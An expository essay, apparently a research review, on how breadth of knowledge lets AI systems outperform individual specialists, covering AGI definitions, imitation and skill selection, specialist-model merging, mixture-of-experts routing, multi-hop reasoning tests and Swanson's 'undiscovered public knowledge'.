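Suppose an exam has equal numbers of questions from 250 subfields, each specialist again scores 90% in one subfield and 30% elsewhere, and a team always gives each question to the right member. A team of k specialists in different subfields then scores 30 + 60k/250 per cent. A generalist who scores 85% would beat every team of up to 229 people and lose to a team of 230. Real specialists know something about neighbouring subfields, so a smaller team would probably be enough to beat the generalist, and a team with a year to prepare could learn a lot. Still,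 the estimate gives a rough sense of how much breadth can help, and 230 people is far fewer than 8 billion.

Ngo drew the same distinction in one of his forecasts. He predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would write practical multi-step plans better than any human. He explained that he meant any one human across many domains, not the best human in each. His example was that AI would write better business plans than any individual could, averaged across all the businesses that had hired the consulting firm McKinsey.

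In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected that a time limit doesn't account for what experts have already learned. His example was the physicist Ed Witten, who could give one-second answers to questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time, because he had spent years developing his intuitions. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions a particular expert had been studying, and that a model would know things about the wider subject that the expert didn't. Byrnes then suggested having Witten pose and answer a question that no AI could answer. Ngo responded that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second, perhaps by connecting two very different fields. They were largely disagreeing about the mix of questions, since Witten wins if he can choose the subject, while a generalist does best if nobody can.

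The more recent *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. It explicitly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do, so an AI gets no credit for having everyone's expertise. Drawing on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, it divides intelligence into ten equally weighted parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

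GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, both OpenAI models. GPT-5 received 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but no points for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time were narrower overall than well-educated people, despite being far better at some tasks. They measured breadth across mental abilities, whereas the argument from breadth concerns subjects and styles. A system can be extremely broad in one sense and narrow in the other, for example if it knows a vast range of subjects but can't form long-term memories.

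Even with the abilities fixed, the total score depends on how their scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares different kinds of averaging. An ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for weakness in memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because one of the ten is zero. The definition requires a score of 100%, so the choice of average affects only how close an uneven system appears to meeting it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a system fails because it must match people in every ability.

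A system with the knowledge of a typical specialist in every field could earn full marks for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which together make up 30% of the score. It would score no higher for knowing 250 subfields than for knowing the basics of each subject. The other 70% depends on abilities such as memory, vision and hearing.

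## Predicting specialists one at a time

On the exam with equal numbers of questions about geology, law and poetry, each of the three specialists averaged 50%. A system trained only to imitate them could score higher without knowing anything they don't, by answering each question as the specialist in that subject would. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, in which a system beats its sources because their separate errors cancel out, and from skill generalization, in which it answers questions that none of its sources could.

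### When imitation beats its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define the general phenomenon. Suppose the training data come from k sources, f₁ to fₖ, each of which gives every possible answer to a question some probability. Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns on a test, for example one point for each correct answer. If f̂ is a predictor trained on the data, transcendence means that

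R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is the best-person standard applied to the people who produced the training data, except that a tie doesn't count.

Plain imitation can't meet this standard if all the sources answer the same questions equally often. The predictor with the lowest loss gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the sources give it. Its expected reward is therefore the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three people score 50%, 60% and 70%, a system that samples its answers in the same proportions as theirs will score 60%. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

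Sampling at a low temperature can avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists with separate fields, assuming each one always answers correctly in its own field and guesses at random in the others. The result also requires the test to include questions from at least two fields.

Suppose the geologist, the lawyer and the poet fit this description and are asked a geology question with four options. The geologist chooses the right option with probability 1, and each of the others chooses it with probability 0.25. Their average probability is 0.5 for the right option and about 0.17 for each wrong one. A system that samples from these averages is right half the time, the same as each specialist's average over the three fields. As the temperature approaches zero, the system always chooses the most likely option and scores 100%.

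The result depends on the specialists guessing at random. If the lawyer and the poet share a misconception and always choose the same wrong option, that option has a probability of two thirds. Lowering the temperature then makes the system choose it every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested low temperatures on chess, where all the sources share one field. They trained one small transformer on online games between players rated up to 1,000 and another on games between players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of about 1,500. The improvement came from skill denoising, which works because different players blunder in different ways. The researchers say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

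### Two specialists

People don't all write about the same subjects equally often, and this gives plain imitation a second way to succeed. Abreu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, with two sources, a and b. For each question x, let r_a(x) be the chance that a answers correctly, and g_a(x) the chance that a text answering x comes from a. Define r_b and g_b in the same way for b. Their theorem states that an imitator can beat both sources only if

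E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over the questions on the test. Roughly, whoever is better at answering a question must also tend to write more about it.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions on geology and law. The geologist is right 90% of the time on geology and 30% on law, and the lawyer is the reverse, so each averages 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the text in their own field, an imitator's score in either field is

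0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%

The imitator beats both the geologist and the lawyer by 18 points, although every answer it gives is one that one of them might have given. If each of them writes equal amounts in both fields, the imitator scores 60% and no longer outscores them.

| Share of a field's text by its own specialist | Imitator's score | Score at very low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 30% |
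| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The last column assumes that each person always gives the same answer to the same question. A very low temperature then makes the system repeat the answer of whoever writes more about the field, so a specialist who writes 80% of the text has the same effect as one who writes all of it. No value in the table exceeds 90%, because selection alone cannot do better than the right specialist.

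The theorem gives a necessary condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Since g_a and g_b add up to 1, the imitator's average score is

½(R_a + R_b) + ½E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)]

where R_a and R_b are the two people's own averages. The better person's average is ½(R_a + R_b) + ½|R_a − R_b|. To beat both people, the imitator therefore needs

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > |R_a − R_b|

The quantity in the theorem has to exceed the gap between the two averages, so a positive value is enough only when the gap is zero.

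For example, suppose the geologist also gets 80% of the law questions right. The geologist now averages 85% and the lawyer still averages 60%. If each again writes 80% of the text in their own field, the quantity in the theorem is 0.21, which is positive but smaller than the gap of 0.25. The imitator scores 78% on geology and 88% on law, for an average of 83%, two points below the geologist. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, the imitator would average 86.5% and outscore the geologist. An all-round expert is hard to outscore by imitation because the imitator mixes the expert's answers with other people's. Nobody comes close to being an expert in all 250 subfields, so the imitator should outscore the best individual much more easily on a large corpus.

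The shares also depend on context. The predictor that scores 78% on a geology question without context would score about 90% after reading text that identifies the author as a geologist.

### Five thousand imaginary fields

To test skill selection in a trained network, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that the network couldn't already know. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names of its people, places and other entities with invented ones. They then sorted the facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as possible fields of expertise, and created imaginary experts who each knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. Each expert was more accurate in some clusters than in others and held false beliefs in place of the facts they didn't know.

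The experts wrote short paragraphs about the invented entities, in sentences with a fixed pattern. A setting called α controlled how closely they kept to their own fields. If an expert's accuracy in a cluster was s, the probability of including a fact from it was

αs + (1 − α)

An expert wrote nothing about clusters in which s was zero when α was 1, but when α was 0.8, the same expert included a fifth of those clusters' facts and got them wrong.

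The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete statements of the facts. With enough experts, it became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy fell as α went down from 1 to 0.8 and the experts wrote more about what they didn't know.

The number of experts matters partly because somebody has to know each fact. If 100 experts each know a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are unknown to all of them. With 500 such experts, less than 1% are unknown.

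The experiment probably makes selection look easier than it is. At an α of 0.8, an expert who knows only 1% of the facts writes falsehoods about 95% of the time. The right answer can still be the most common one across all the experts, because the researchers drew each expert's false beliefs at random and those beliefs rarely agree. Some of GPT-2's accuracy may therefore have come from skill denoising. Denoising worked very well in a separate experiment, where GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly although each of the 100 experts knew only a random 20% of the facts and had no special field.

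### Topics where the misinformed write most

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A popular mistake does little harm if the people who make it seldom write about the subject. Many people think that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the moon, but most published explanations of the phases are by people who know better. The opposite may be true of systems for winning at roulette, because believers can write about them at length, while a statistician has little to add after explaining that they all lose money in the long run.

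In the table for the geologist and the lawyer, an imitator scores 42% if specialists write only 20% of the text in their own fields. That is worse than either person's average, and a low temperature reduces the score further. Lowering the temperature improves the score when the best-informed answer is also the most common one, but reduces it when the most common answer is a shared mistake.

A few such topics would not cancel the advantage of breadth. If specialists wrote 80% of the text in nine tenths of the fields and 20% in the remaining tenth, the imitator would average 74.4%, still well above 60%. But its overall score would not show which answers to distrust, and someone who asked only about roulette would get better answers from almost any statistician.

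The network may still contain the right answer in these cases. A good predictor has to represent both the statistician and the believer, and it can use the style of a question to infer which of them is more likely to reply. Later training can also make the network more likely to give the statistician's answer, even though the believer's is more common.

### Generalists assembled from specialist models

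Skill selection needs only a collection of specialists and a good way of choosing among them. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) built a language model this way in *Branch-Train-Merge*. They trained one model on mixed text, made eight copies, and continued training each copy on a different kind of text, such as US court opinions. To predict a new document, they averaged the copies' predictions, weighted by the same rule that distinguished the geologist from the novelist.

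The results are in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to a loss of 4 bits per token. The table gives results for the largest models in the study, which each have 1.3 billion parameters and the same total number of training steps.

| System | Eight familiar kinds of text | Eight new kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 14.2 | 18.4 |
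| Eight models trained on random shares of the text | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Eight specialists with no shared training | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight specialists copied from a shared model | 13.0 | 16.3 |

The specialists copied from a shared model beat the single model by 0.13 bits per token on familiar text and 0.17 on new text. Together they have eight times as many parameters, but that can't fully explain the gain, because eight models trained on random shares of the text did worse than a single model. Shared training helped more on new kinds of text than on familiar ones, where it made so little difference that separately trained specialists seem to be enough.

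In a larger experiment, 64 specialists with 350 million parameters each together matched a single model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with about 2.5 times as much computation. Eight of the 64 were enough to predict any given kind of text almost as well as the full set. For film reviews, the specialist in film and television reviews received 66% of the weight.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) also trains its specialists separately, but then merges them into one network, where different specialists' parts can process different tokens of the same sentence. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their text. Each organisation trains its own specialist alongside a fixed copy of the same public model, so that all the specialists learn to work with that model. In a test with specialists in mathematics, code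 and educational text, the average scores over eight groups of benchmarks were as follows.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Another model chooses one specialist per question | 40.8 |
| Best of the four models for each group of benchmarks | 46.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the text, with equal computation | 46.3 |
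| One model trained on all the text, with twice the computation | 51.5 |

The third row tests skill selection most directly. Its result was worse than using the mathematics specialist for everything, because the chooser often chose wrongly. The fourth row shows what a perfect choice for each group would have achieved. FlexOlmo did slightly better, and beat the best of the four models in seven of the eight groups, though some of the margins were small given that the tests had 100 questions per task. The merged network also does more computation for each token than any of its specialists, so its lead doesn't prove that it combines their knowledge.

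The strongest system in the table had access to all the text and twice the computation, and it beat the best of the four models in every group. With equal computation, one network trained on everything did slightly worse than the separately trained parts. Neither method has a clear advantage on this evidence.

The same approach can extend to later training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separately trained specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to an existing model. The combined model scored an average of 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 31.3 for the original model and 50.5 for one retrained on everything together. Averaging the parameters of fully trained specialists instead gave 6.5, so separate training needs some way to keep the parts compatible.

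*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing large generalist models with "societies" of small specialist ones. A coordinating model would divide a question about a new medicine, for instance, between a legal model and a biochemical one. The proposal is mostly a plan for future work, and its main aims are to reduce energy use and improve reasoning. If it succeeded, the system as a whole would be extremely broad, although no single network would be.

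### Specialisation inside one network

Many current models already consist partly of separable pieces. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, which engineers call "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. Recent measurements show that the experts divide the work much less neatly than they would if, as the name suggests, one handled law and another chemistry.

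One way to test whether a model handles fields separately is to delete most of its sub-networks and see whether it still works in one field. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) did this with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that has 128 sub-networks per layer and uses eight for each token. When they kept only the 25% most relevant to a field, accuracy in that field fell by more than 10 percentage points. The model had mostly sorted tokens by grammatical role, with prepositions going to one group of sub-networks and proper names to another, so almost any document would use both groups.

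The researchers then trained a second model, EMO, with the added rule that all the tokens in a document had to use sub-networks from the same limited pool. Although the documents weren't labelled by subject, EMO grouped text that way, with separate clusters for topics such as health and US politics. Keeping only a quarter of its sub-networks lowered its performance by only about one percentage point. The complete model did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge (42.8% against 42.4% on MMLU) and slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%). A network can evidently keep its fields fairly separate with little loss of performance, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

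Other studies of ordinary models also found that sub-networks rarely match human subjects. For each sub-network, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features of a text that best predicted when the router would choose it. If each sub-network had one subject, its 20 features should have fallen into one cluster of related meanings. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. The typical sub-network therefore handles many small, unrelated topics. One possible reason is that unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they can share a sub-network without interfering with each other.

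*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of sub-networks that are active in nearly every field. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

Fields look more distinct at the level of individual neurons, the units that make up each sub-network. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined neurons in six models. For mathematics, medicine, code and several other kinds of text, they found the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same field shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The neurons that mattered to only one field were spread over many sub-networks,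 but 66% to 83% of them were in a minority of sub-networks where that field was over-represented. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether sub-networks specialise.

Models also differ in how separately they route different fields. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored this separation from 0 for identical routing to 1 for no overlap. Qwen3 models scored between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on the field, while DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 scored between 0.22 and 0.42. All of these models do well in a wide range of subjects, so breadth doesn't seem to require any particular degree of separation.

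### How one field helps or harms another

The specialist models behind FlexOlmo show that training a network on one field can greatly improve or worsen its performance in others, so fields are not completely independent. Shi and colleagues made each specialist by training a copy of the public model further on 50 billion tokens of a single kind of text. These are some of the results from their larger experiment, which had seven specialists.

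| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Code | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 28.0 |
| Code specialist | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| Educational text specialist | 56.5 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 51.8 |
| Creative writing specialist | 31.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| All combined in FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 62.2 |

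Training on mathematics brought the code score to 15.8, three quarters of what training on code achieved. Training on code, however, slightly lowered the mathematics score. Mathematical text may teach step-by-step procedures that are useful in programming, or the mathematics collection may have contained some code.

After training on code alone, the model's score on MMLU fell almost to the 25% that guessing would give. Training on 50 billion tokens of only code does nothing to preserve a network's knowledge of history, so its parameters drift until much of that knowledge is gone. The drop doesn't mean that programming and general knowledge conflict. The combined model kept most of what each specialist had learned and did better on MMLU than any of them.

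Morrison and colleagues found similar effects in later training. Their mathematics specialist improved from 11.8 to 22.1 on code but fell from 25.3 to 19.8 on tool use. Part of the improvement on code probably came from something other than the mathematics data, because even the safety specialist reached 15.7 on code, and all the specialists received some general training data. Training one model on the new fields in succession gave an overall score of 45.3, compared with 47.8 for retraining it on all of them together. The order of training can therefore matter, as well as the choice of fields.

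Training on everything together prevents most of this forgetting, but the fields still compete for the model's limited capacity. Li and colleagues found that their single model became worse, on average, at predicting each kind of text as they added more kinds to its training. Adding a specialist to their collection couldn't have this effect, because it left the existing specialists unchanged. The single model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the competition should be weaker in the much larger networks behind current chatbots. If some competition always remains, predictions in rare fields are the most likely to get worse.

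## Answering questions that need two specialists

Skill selection can at best match the right specialist, but some questions are beyond any single specialist. Deciding whether an export ban covers a particular encryption algorithm, for example, may take both a lawyer and a cryptographer. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill generalization" for a single system's ability to answer such questions. Language models can do this to some extent, and much more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps.

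### Three hidden numbers

Cunningham uses a small mathematical model to show how two people's records can contain an answer that neither person could give. In the model, the answer to every question is a total of the same three hidden numbers, such as 5, 2 and 1, with some added and others subtracted.

The first person has seen that the three numbers add up to 8, and that the total is 4 if the second number is subtracted instead of added. The second number must therefore be (8 − 4) / 2 = 2, but the other two could be any pair that adds up to 6. The second person has also seen the total of 8, and that it becomes 6 if the third number is subtracted instead of added. The third number must therefore be 1, but the first two could be any pair that adds up to 7.

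The right answer to a new question is the first number minus the other two, or 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. In Cunningham's model, people who know only the sum of two numbers split it evenly, because they have no reason to think either is larger.

| Who answers | First number | Second number | Third number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Second person | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 |
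| Average of the two people | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Someone with both records | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging gives a worse answer than the second person's guess, and choosing the better-informed person's guess still gives −1. Only someone with both records can work out the right answer. They must also assume, as the two people do, that every answer is a total of the same three numbers. A system that memorised both records without this assumption could not work out the answer to the new question.

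The two people also have to write down what they saw rather than what they guessed. Cunningham conjectures that if both wrote answers to every possible question, a computer that imitated them would learn the average of their beliefs. It would answer 2.5 where the first person had seen 4, and 4 where the second person had seen 6. Pooling their answers would make the computer less accurate than each person on the questions that person knew best.

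### Facts that different experts know

To test skill generalization in a trained network, Abreu and colleagues reused their database of about 54,500 invented facts covering roughly 25,000 entities. In one example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. A two-step question would ask who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. If one expert knows only the first fact and another knows only the second, neither can answer it alone.

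This time each imaginary expert knew a single cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 two-step statements for which one expert knew both facts, so that the model could learn how such statements work. Then they tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions that combined facts from different experts.

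| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on single facts and all 80,000 two-step statements | 34% |
| The same, with more varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so missing knowledge can't explain the score of 34%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step statements, but narrow specialists can supply only so many. If four facts lead to a place and four lead from it, they form 16 two-step combinations. When two experts each know a different half of each kind, each can form only four combinations, and the other eight need both experts. Dividing the same facts among more experts creates more questions that need two of them and leaves fewer examples to learn from.

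Abreu and colleagues explain why the examples should help. A network could memorise the answer to every two-step statement, or it could store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. If it favours whichever method needs fewer stored entries, it will learn to combine facts once

number of two-step statements ≥ number of single facts + cost of combining them

With 80,000 statements and 54,500 facts, a network should combine facts rather than memorise statements if combining adds fewer than 25,500 entries. The score of 34% suggests that real networks don't follow this rule closely. One possible reason is that an ordinary transformer processes text through a fixed series of layers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, explain that such a network cannot reuse the layers that found the first fact, so it needs another copy of the facts in later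 layers. Two full copies would take 109,000 entries, which is more than the 80,000 needed to memorise the statements.

Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Galadron Abyss", it only has to recall who governs that place. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns skill generalization back into skill selection, because some expert knows the fact needed at each step. The model recalled single facts well, so it is unclear why accuracy was not much higher.

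The system could still count as superhuman by the best-per-question standard, since it answers questions that no individual expert can answer. But two experts could give the same answers after a short conversation, without either learning a new skill. The achievement is that one system does the work of a small team. The questions also specified which facts to combine and in what order. In real work, the hardest part may be noticing that a legal problem depends on a point of cryptography.

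### Two facts in a single step

A stricter test requires the model to answer immediately, without first writing down a result that one of the two specialists could have supplied. Success would show that the model can combine both specialists' knowledge in one prediction.

Small networks usually fail this test unless their training text has combined facts about the same people or things. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, an employer and a friend. The training text contained biographies of everyone, but it included two-step statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. The networks were then trained to answer questions about some members of that group. They scored up to 78% on two-step questions about the group's other members.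 On people who appeared only in biographies, they never scored above 2%, even when they recalled 97% of the single facts. Two-step statements that named the friend didn't help unless the training text also included statements that left the name out.

Larger models can fail in the same way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people's spouses and birthplaces. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them if they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could answer immediately when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt.

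Specialists normally write about their own fields in separate documents, so this result seems to be evidence against skill generalization. But the models could combine a newly learned fact with one they already knew. After learning that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Kevin, was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that the failures may be partly due to the artificial facts and the artificial way the models were taught them.

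Tests with real facts can err in the other direction. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" without using her birth year, because her name often appeared near that country's in its training data.

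*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, posted in January 2026, tests less predictable combinations. To answer one question, a model must add the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900 and give the day of the month on which that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won the 1957 prize, and he was born on 7 November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing any steps. Overall, it scored 60% on two-step questions and 34% on three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4.

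Gemini's scores depended on a prompt that counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the network more computation before it had to answer. Without the counting, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The improvement since GPT-4 is still large, and models stronger than Gemini have since come out. The scores are weaker evidence about obscure facts, which only a few specialists write about, because the facts in these questions are well known and probably appear in many contexts in the training text.

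### Combining skills

Models can also have trouble combining skills they learn from examples in a prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on tasks such as replacing two words with their opposites and swapping their order, so that "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". Accuracy rose with more examples of the combined task but usually fell with more examples of the separate tasks. The models often matched the question to one of the separate tasks and performed only that task.

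Performance also depends on the kind of reasoning. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt gave a 7-billion-parameter model every fact it needed. The model solved 94% to 97% of the problems about where objects were, 73% to 79% of those about family relationships, and none of those that required a chain of sums. Stronger models can do much better with facts in the prompt. In the tests that included the lanthanum question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three lookups perfectly when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem.

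Reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills by rewarding correct answers to combined problems. Rewarding the separate skills is much less effective. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. Its score on one skill rose by nearly 70 percentage points, but its scores on most combined problems improved little. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not improve its score on problems that required both. The largest gain on combined problems was 15 points, for a pair of closely related skills.

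*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training models on single operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list, with training them on sequences of operations. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on long sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

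Studies disagree about whether a model needs some training on combined examples before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can create new skills by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this claim with an experiment in which a network learned to solve combined problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even when given many more attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones only if its earlier training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could already solve the separate parts.

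This is probably because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, and a model that almost never combines two skills correctly by chance provides too few. A model that has never seen law applied to cryptography might therefore need a few worked examples before practice can help.

Skills learned separately may not work in combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes small blocks of learned numbers, each of which made a fixed model perform one operation. One block moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. With both blocks in the same prompt, the models' average accuracy at performing both operations was at most 7.6%. When the models wrote down the first result and applied the second operation to it, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

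The researchers then trained some blocks alongside particular partners, and median accuracy on one model rose to 98.0%. It fell to 12.7% when they replaced the partners with other blocks that did the same operations equally well. The blocks had apparently learned to work with specific partners rather than with any block that did the same operation. A generalist assembled from separately trained specialists could have the same problem. This matters less for an ordinary language model, which learns all its fields together in one network.

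### Translation without a common speaker

Translating between two languages that have no speaker in common is a natural example of skill generalization, but it is hard to document. Cunningham first says that language models could do this in principle, but that he knows of no explicit confirmation. Later in the same essay, he presents it as something they already do.

Many pairs of languages must have no speaker in common. The world's roughly 7,000 languages form about 24.5 million pairs, and even a polyglot with some ability in 54 languages covers only 1,431 of them. For example, very probably no one speaks both a small language in the Amazon and one in New Guinea. But small languages also tend to have little written text, so models are likely to translate worst between them.

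Nobody could check such a translation by reading both versions. A researcher could ask one person to translate the original into English and another to translate the model's version into English, then compare the results. But the same two people could also have produced the translation by going through English. A model that translates through English, whether it writes the English out or represents it internally, does by itself what those two people could do together.

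A better test would use information that English tends to lose. Many languages have one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that doesn't. If a model preserved this distinction when translating between two such languages, even where English would just say "we", that would be evidence that it had connected the two languages more directly. Two careful translators could still match it by adding a note, so the test would be better evidence of how the model works than of whether it can outperform a team.

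### What prediction rewards

A base model gains from combining two fields only when doing so helps it predict the text, and text that combines any particular pair of fields is probably rare. The 250 subfields in OpenAlex form 31,125 pairs. If 1% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens combined two subfields, the average pair would have about 3 million tokens, while the average subfield would have 40 billion. The 1% is only an assumption, and the real distribution must be very uneven, since text often combines biology with chemistry but hardly ever phonetics with tax law.

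Even when a passage draws on two fields, its author has usually combined them already, so a predictor can treat a field like biochemistry as one more specialty. The exceptions are passages that depend on a measurement or on several people's knowledge.

In Cunningham's example with the hidden numbers, the best prediction depends on the kind of document. It is −2 if the next words report the first person's guess and 2 if they report a measurement of the true total. Cunningham makes a similar point about astronomy. After a question about where Venus will be on a certain date, the best prediction is the answer people would give, but after the start of a sentence recording where Venus was observed, it is the planet's true position. A base model might therefore be able to combine two specialists' knowledge and still give one specialist's wrong answer to a direct question.

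Balesni and colleagues note that the training score does not favour combining two facts over memorising the answer. Zhang and Chen found that training on every token can even make a network worse at combining facts. In their experiments, three existing network designs answered at most 1.2% of two-step questions whose intermediate entity had never linked two facts in a training sentence. A network they designed for the task reached 78% on average, then fell to 49% as training continued, although it still remembered the single facts. When they trained it to predict only the answers, it stayed at about 99%. They traced the fall to the later stage of the computation, where the network looks up the second fact, but could not explain why it happened.

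The networks were tiny and the sentences all followed a fixed pattern, so the same decline may not occur in large models. A real corpus also gives a predictor many more chances to learn how to combine knowledge. Mathematical solutions, legal arguments and repair manuals all use the result of one step in the next. A predictor that learns this procedure from authors who knew every step could apply it to fields that no author has combined, especially if it can write the steps down.

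## Whether wide knowledge has led to discoveries

A system with the knowledge of thousands of specialists might find connections that all of them have missed. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that medical journals contain many such connections, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Language models are trained on far more text than Swanson could read, yet for several years they seemed to find almost no connections of this kind. In 2026 they began to produce new proofs in mathematics, at least one of which links methods from different fields.

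### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson's first example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. His inference had three steps:

1. Some people with Raynaud's have unusually thick blood, with red cells that don't bend easily.
2. Fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

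The first two statements had been published, but in separate sets of articles. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's. No citations linked the two sets.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern. One literature reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C, so anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C. If neither literature cites the other and no article cites both, perhaps nobody has considered them together. Somebody might still have had the idea without publishing it, so Swanson and Smalheiser speak only of public knowledge.

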